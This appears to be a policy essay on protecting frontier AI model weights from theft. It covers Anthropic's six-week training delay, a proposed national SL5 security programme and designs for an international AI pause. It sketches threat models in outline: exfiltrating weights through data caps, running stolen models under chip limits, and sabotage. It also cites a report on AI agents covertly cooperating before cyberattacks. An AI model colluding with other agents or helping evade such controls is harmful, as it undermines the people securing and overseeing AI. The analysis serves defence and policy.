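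Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Like any release pause, this also gives the new models some protection against theft.

Constantin adds that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That suggests a thorough search, but an "issue" can be anything from an outdated setting to a flaw that gives attackers access to the weights, and readers can't tell from the total how many remain.

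A company can estimate how many serious flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and the other finds 150, with 120 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the flaws the first team found, so its 150 are probably about 60% of all the flaws, for a total of about 250. Together the teams have found 230, leaving about 20. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult flaws, as they might if they used the same AI model to search.

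*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes replacing outside software as part of the effort to make the weights harder to steal. Replacing it would prevent attacks like SolarWinds, in which intruders get in through a supplier's update. But rewriting a large body of software usually takes far longer than six weeks.

According to Constantin, Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees from making models more capable to safety and security work in the months before the essay. More than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. They come from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models), and Wright quotes the essay's statement that they will stay in their new work "for the indefinite future". The accounts don't give the number who will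 work on security. Few AI researchers have experience defending against states, but these people know the training systems well and could help move those systems onto the restricted clusters.

The transfers may matter more than the delay. Anthropic would do six weeks of security work during a six-week delay if its level of effort stayed the same. If the transfers raised that effort by a quarter for a year, they would add the equivalent of 13 weeks of work. The quarter is a guess, but a lasting increase would keep adding work after training resumes. The transfers also take experienced people away from building more capable models.

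### Two measures of the time gained

Lifland estimates for the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though the weights of Anthropic's next model will exist at least six weeks later than planned. Dangerous capabilities can be delayed by less than the weights because research continues during the delay.

In a footnote, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had not paused smaller-scale research, which would let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Researchers can test ideas on small models and begin the large run in January with better methods. They mainly lose the help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If, for illustration, that help would have made research 6% faster, the 42-day delay would make later advances arrive about 2.5 days late.

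Taken literally, Lifland's figure means that Anthropic recovers about 93% to 95% of the lost time, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "far from all". The two men may be describing different delays. Amodei seems to mean the delay to the next model, while Lifland means the delay to dangerous capabilities, which might arrive with a later model.

METR, an AI evaluation group, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself is responsible for much of the change, according to ABC News. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in about twelve weeks a year earlier.

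For theft, the relevant measure depends on which weights need protection.

| Weights to protect | Extra time from the delay before they exist |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's next pretrained model | At least six weeks |
| A later model that is the first with dangerous capabilities | Two to three days, perhaps slightly more |
| Anthropic's existing models | None |
| Comparable models at rival companies | None |

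The delay gives the security team six more weeks to prepare for the next model, because its weights cannot be stolen before they exist. Amodei forecast in September that the danger would come between March and September 2027, and a model that starts pretraining in January could well be finished in that period. Six weeks is the better measure of the gain if the next model is the one that most needs protection, but if the real danger comes a generation later, the team gains only a few days, plus whatever the additional staff achieve.

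Anthropic may still produce new weights worth stealing during the six weeks. It announced a delay only to pretraining, and further reinforcement learning can make an existing model more capable.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice while AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait would therefore give defenders more time before later models arrive than the training delay does, but it would not protect the model just trained.

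### How much security fits into six weeks

Anthropic can change settings and permissions in six weeks. OpenAI closed the gap in its network filter and tested the repair in eleven days. In a few more weeks, a company could delete spare copies of its weights, withdraw access from people who rarely need it, and disconnect a group of existing machines from most of its network. A full review of its code might not fit, since Microsoft needed about two months to review Windows with 8,500 people working on nothing else. Anthropic's six weeks also include Christmas and New Year.

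Most of the measures that protect against state attackers take longer than six weeks. Researchers probably need months to get used to working with signed code and a cap on outgoing data. Under the SL5 Task Force's plan, a lab that already had its buildings, chips and vetted staff would still need three to six months to switch on full protection, two to four times the length of Anthropic's delay. Constructing a shielded building or redesigning a chip takes years.

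In early December, the Financial Times' sources put Anthropic at or just below SL3. From there, the company might reach a solid SL3 in six weeks but would be very unlikely to reach SL4. This estimate could be too pessimistic if the delay covers the last part of a longer programme. Anthropic had started its research projects on unusually strong security by April, and the first staff transfers came before the essay.

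Outsiders have little evidence for deciding which is right. Press accounts of the essay include no target security level, no test that Anthropic must pass before it resumes training, and no outside measurement of its security. Anthropic might make good progress by January and still be unable to stop a capable intelligence service. It could name its target level without helping attackers much, and people would then know whether the delay is meant to stop criminals or states.

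Amodei wants the law to be stricter than this. According to Deutscher, Amodei proposes that auditors from a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation use simulated cyberattacks to measure how well companies protect their weights. He also wants the government to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Under these rules, a company in Anthropic's position would have to satisfy someone outside the company before January.

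The embedded evaluators could do part of this job now by checking that the restricted clusters exist and work as Anthropic describes. But METR, the group Amodei gives as an example, is known for testing AI models, and breaking into a well-defended network requires different skills.

### Whether six weeks is substantial

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would cut its lead nearly in half. The same delay would cut a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers by between 12% and 23%.

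This shows how much Anthropic is giving up, which makes the company more believable than if it had only made promises. But it is a poor measure of how much protection the delay will provide. Amodei also wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that time, and Lifland's two to three days is less than 1%.

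Lifland considers the essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland would also rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on Amodei's capability thresholds. Such limits would apply to the work that shrinks a six-week delay to a few days, but they would not make a company spend the time on security.

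In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who had written about Anthropic's withdrawn promise as thezvi, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

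Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks that Anthropic's push to stay ahead also drives other companies to race towards superintelligence. He calls even Anthropic's "top" security "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a rival that copied the delay and its security standard would still be badly protected. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

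The mechanism also works better for practices that outsiders can see. Recruits and journalists can tell that a company has postponed a model, but not how well it guards its weights. Rivals therefore have more reason to copy the announcement than the security work.

### Commercial pressure during the delay

Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay appeared less than two weeks later. The company had new shareholders to satisfy, and its rivals were still working. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before the essay. On the day of the essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter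 AI".

But OpenAI had slowed down too. Deutscher reports that, in the same post, its leaders described taking a similar step with their next flagship model. If the two delays are about equally long, Anthropic has lost little ground to OpenAI, and the sacrifice Amodei describes is smaller than it looks.

Even so, Anthropic moved people to security despite being under more commercial pressure than it would be in a general pause, which is mildly encouraging about how companies would use one. That pressure probably limited the length of the delay. A company that is a few months ahead can delay for weeks and keep its lead, but not for the years that a shielded data centre might take to build.

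Investors don't seem to have objected. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the market values weight security, but it is some evidence that a newly listed company can announce a short delay. With the $81 billion, Anthropic also did not need a new model to pay for the work.

Wright describes sceptics who accuse Anthropic of hiding monopolistic ambitions behind empty talk of safety while it develops AI at full speed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose a deception on a matter this public.

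The staff transfers are hard to explain as ordinary scheduling, because they move senior people off model development with no return date. The November start date is easier to doubt, since outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the training run would have begun then. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's training plans could check this.

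## Two larger proposals: a national security programme and a pause of several years

Anthropic's six weeks are a small fraction of the years it seems to take to reach SL5, and no company is likely to stop for years on its own. Two larger proposals could supply the time. In one, the US government would develop the protection while companies continued training, so that it was ready before anyone needed it. In the other, the United States and China would agree to hold back more capable models for years. Supporters of such an agreement care mostly about whether anyone can control superintelligent AI, but the agreement would also depend heavily on preventing the theft of existing models.

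### What the national programme would build

Nevo's proposal for IFP is a national "sprint" of two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the agencies, and the work would fall into five areas.

| Area | Main tasks | Agencies in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit the labs' code and everything it depends on; rewrite insecure parts; make formal verification usable by non-specialists | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
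| Hardware | Develop tamper-resistant parts; trace supply chains down to shipping routes | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department |
| People | Screen staff faster and more closely; give them a way to report threats | CISA |
| Facilities | Study, test and then construct highly secure data centres | Defense and Energy Departments |
| Shared operations | Attack the labs' systems every quarter to test them; share intelligence about threats | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA |

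Much of this is beyond any single company. Closer screening may require exceptions to employment law, and IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. IFP also suggests that the government could stockpile critical AI components, much as it stores oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. It adds that some employees may eventually need special protection.

The data centres would come in stages. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would set up small pilot sites to test individual parts of SL5 and train staff. In an emergency, a pilot site could also store the weights of a model that a lab found to be dangerous only after training it. This use could be the most valuable part of the programme in the short run, because a few terabytes of weights can be moved quickly once a secure site exists. The lab would still have to delete its other copies.

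Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, and IFP estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The history of one of those laboratories, Los Alamos, suggests that government ownership does not guarantee security. The contract would have to reward the operator for lasting protection, and GAO found that the Los Alamos contract did too little of this.

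A programme that began in early 2027 would end in 2029 or early 2030. That schedule looks optimistic for the full-scale data centres, since their construction is supposed to wait for the pilots. Finishing then may also be too late. In the earlier example, tripling the effort would get the work done in under two years, but the slowest measure would still not be ready until two years after the dangerous model arrived. Without a pause, measures with long lead times can be ready in time only if work on them starts early.

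### Whether anyone would use the tools

IFP wants the country to have the option of SL5 and leaves open whether adoption should be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily". This makes the programme easier to support, because no lab has to slow down for it, but it also means the government could spend tens of billions of dollars on protection that no lab uses.

This would happen in the earlier example of a $2 billion security programme, which was worth $500 million to the company but cost it $1.6 billion in ground lost to rivals. Even if the government paid all the direct costs by providing free tools, the company would still lose $1.1 billion by adopting the programme, because most of the cost came from losing ground to rivals.

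The government could make up the difference. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to labs that reach a given security level. Labs need a great deal of power and construction, so these incentives could be valuable, though in the example they would have to be worth more than $1.1 billion.

A legal requirement would cost the government less and would apply to every American lab at once, so none would fall behind the others by complying. OpenAI has asked governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear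 plants. The hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the rule would help secure model weights only if the agencies made weight security one of the required safeguards.

The US government does not appear to have taken on a programme of IFP's size by late 2026. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged it to treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of "a private business decision", which suggests it had not yet accepted that responsibility. Smaller or classified efforts may exist, and DARPA was already working on software rewriting and formal verification when IFP proposed expanding both.

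In the summer of 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models, but it is not releasing the document, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Evaluations can show which models most need protection, but they don't protect them.

### Two designs for a long pause

The stricter of the two main designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used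 for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

Governments would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence and move AI chips into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. The conditions for lifting the halt might include years of success in alignment research and strong controls against misuse and proliferation.

The other design is a slowdown that lets companies continue training under supervision. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a slowdown, called Plan A, in a scenario where the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote when they published it that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will follow it.

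Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, would accept either design. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development but proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes security against state attackers a basic requirement of any deal, because leaked weights would greatly speed up secret AI projects and make misuse more likely. The group considers a leak survivable for now, but thinks weight security will probably be necessary once models are as capable as top human experts.

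Plan A therefore needs something close to SL5 early in the slowdown, and could not use the whole period to develop it. The national programme would help if it began in 2027 and kept to its schedule, because its tools would then be ready around the time of the scenario's 2029 deal.

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on controlling chips, training and research, which works best if the halt comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. They point out that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Its weights would then need to be deleted or guarded for as long as the halt lasted.

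### Theft as a way to break a pause

A stolen model stays at the frontier for as long as a pause lasts, so it gives a government that wants to cheat a better starting point.

How much this matters depends on how close the permitted models are to dangerous ones. Arms-control negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to build a weapon, starting from what an agreement allows. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. An AI agreement faces an extra difficulty because, unlike a stock of uranium, a capable model helps to develop the next one.

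Suppose a secret project's own models are one year of work behind the permitted level. If it steals a permitted model, it saves that year and also works faster with the model's help. In the table, the stolen model makes research 1.2 times as fast in the first row, 1.5 times as fast in the second, and twice as fast in the third. Any help from the project's own models is ignored, and all the figures are illustrative.

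| Work left between the permitted level and a dangerous model | Breakout time without theft | Breakout time with a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 8 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 3 months |

If inspectors need a year to discover a secret project, they catch it in time in every row if the project uses its own weights, but only in the first row if it starts with a stolen model. A pause that permits very capable models therefore needs better weight security than one that halts development earlier. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by deleting the most capable models, though everyone would lose the benefits of those models and some developers would surely refuse.

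The other controls in a pause would not reveal the theft itself. By monitoring chips and electricity, inspectors can find a large training run that uses thousands of chips, but they would miss someone copying a file, which takes hardly any.

Running the stolen model might not be conspicuous either. Scher and colleagues would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. A 2-terabyte model compressed tenfold would fit easily, so a thief could run it for a few users without exceeding the chip limit. Training a successor would take far more chips, so monitoring is most likely to catch a thief who tries that.

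Weak security could also discourage governments from joining a pause. A government that expects a rival to steal its best model gets less from the rival's promise not to train one.

### Secrecy against inspection

The United States and China would each want proof that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first, and list leaks of sensitive information among their plan's drawbacks. IFP's secure data centres would admit only vetted people whose presence was necessary for operations. Scher and colleagues' plan would require letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, which would be a security breach under IFP's plan.

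A complete halt makes inspections easier to manage, because inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training a large model. They can do much of that by comparing declarations with what they find on site, without seeing any code, but they would still be near machines that hold valuable weights. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections. IFP wants the government to fund closely related hardware, so the national programme could make a pause easier to verify even if the labs never used its other tools.

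If training continues under supervision, inspectors need to understand the training they inspect, which exposes the methods as well as the machines. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares four arrangements and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of them. It calls these guesses very rough and says they were not made by security experts.

The last column below adds a calculation based on the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, at which the computing power needed falls by a factor of three each year. If supervised research kept up that rate, the computing power needed would fall ninefold in two years, and a secret project would get whatever part of that gain leaked. Plan A would hold progress well below that rate, so the true figures should be smaller.

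| Arrangement | What leaves the research sites | Share of algorithms leaked | Secret project's saving in computing power after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% | 4.4-fold |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, and researchers going home | 47% | 2.8-fold |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors stay on site | 14% | 1.4-fold |
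| Ban on large-scale AI research | No new algorithms to leak | No estimate | None |

The AI Futures Project recommends the first arrangement, which leaks the most. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". The group worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If research were public, independent experts could look for mistakes in a company's safety argument, and no company could gain an advantage from a secret method. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, makes a similar case, that people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them.

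Total transparency also simplifies the security problem, because the plan doesn't require guarding algorithms, which are harder to protect than weights. But anyone who wants to cheat would already have the methods and lack only weights and chips, so controls on both would have to work very well.

The plan's cap on outgoing data may be too loose to prevent the theft of model weights. The plan would let about 1 megabyte per second leave the research data centres, auction that capacity and publish a copy of everything sent. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to leave. A thief who bought only 1% of the capacity would need more than six years, or about eight months if the model were compressed tenfold, and either would fit within the eleven-year slowdown. The thief would also have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data, since the public could examine every byte. This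 is a real obstacle, but the cap alone would not stop a state that was willing to wait.

Restarting AI development after a pause would strain secrecy more than stopping it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses this in the tenth essay of a series on AI alignment. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a neutral regulator that keeps the details from competitors, much as aircraft makers do. An international body would have staff from rival countries, and the American government would assume that anything it showed them would reach Beijing at once. If China also had a secret project, each approval would help that project.

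Carlsmith sees no easy solution. Sharing all the methods would remove the problem, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage, and he expects its security agencies to object strongly. The problem would be milder in a pause meant only to secure weights, because inspectors could count copies and test the cap on outgoing data without learning how a company trains its models.

### If the United States pauses alone

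An American pause without an agreement would avoid foreign inspectors but leave foreign rivals free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even the quickest plans for SL5 take about two years, so for the last year and a half of a two-year pause, American labs would be improving security for models that were no better than China's and might be worse.

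Carlsmith calls this kind of pause "burning a lead", and it can last only as long as the lead. Limiting a rival's access to chips would lengthen the lead. He calculates that if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Those periods are long enough for much of the work on SL5, but a rival with half the leader's computing power would catch up in only eight months.

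In her 2025 talk, Thiergart answered a related objection, that securing American weights is pointless if China is catching up anyway. She thinks close competition increases the danger of sabotage. Once AI does most AI research, a lead of a few weeks might decide the race, so each side has more reason to secretly damage the other's models or slow their development. Other states with strong cyber capabilities would still want to attack, too. *Implications of the AI security gap* goes further and argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe.

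This is a good reason to keep working on security after China has caught up. It is a weaker reason to pause unilaterally, because if a few weeks' delay can lose the race, a two-year pause certainly can. A saboteur also has less to disrupt at a paused lab, but could still tamper with the models the lab has in use.

How much other states would gain from stealing weights depends on whether Chinese developers publish theirs. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up, so stolen weights would be very valuable to it in the meantime. But many Chinese developers publish their weights. If they kept doing so during an American pause, other states could download a comparable model and would have little reason to steal one. Beijing might stop publication once the models became dangerous enough, which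 would make theft from either country attractive again.

Carlsmith doubts that a rival will necessarily race whatever the United States does. He gives an illustrative example in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. A country does better to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which is probably more than winning is worth. Both countries waiting can therefore be as stable as both racing, and a country that assumes its rival will race may cause it to do so. The example assumes that both governments believe in the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that one of them may not.

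### The costs of restraint

Even a perfectly run pause would delay any benefits of safe superintelligence. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve that, but perhaps not several decades.

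This year-by-year test does not suit weight security well. Each year of alignment research may reduce the risk a little, but a shielded building protects nothing until it is finished. A three-year pause that ended after two could lose most of its benefit against state attackers and still have caused two years of delay. Anyone planning a pause around SL5 would therefore want good evidence that the pause could last its full term.

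Carlsmith is more worried about two political risks. A pause could give authoritarian states time to catch up, or reveal American methods to them through inspections and safety reviews. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A pause could also concentrate power, particularly if governments merged AI development into one project or if one country used military dominance to enforce the rules.

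Government-owned SL5 data centres raise a version of the second concern. If the most capable models could run only in a few such buildings, whoever controlled the buildings would have considerable power over the companies, even in a programme designed not to interfere with their research. This risk would be smaller at IFP's facilities if several companies operated them and kept control of their own models.

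Carlsmith still favours preparing to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". He thinks controls on chips could probably hold off the most dangerous models for at least a few years, but doubts that governments could police research on algorithms for decades. A few years is also about how long SL5 is supposed to take. He would rather have a standing rule that developers must meet a standard before each new step than a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under such a rule, a lab would have to show that it could protect the next model before training it.
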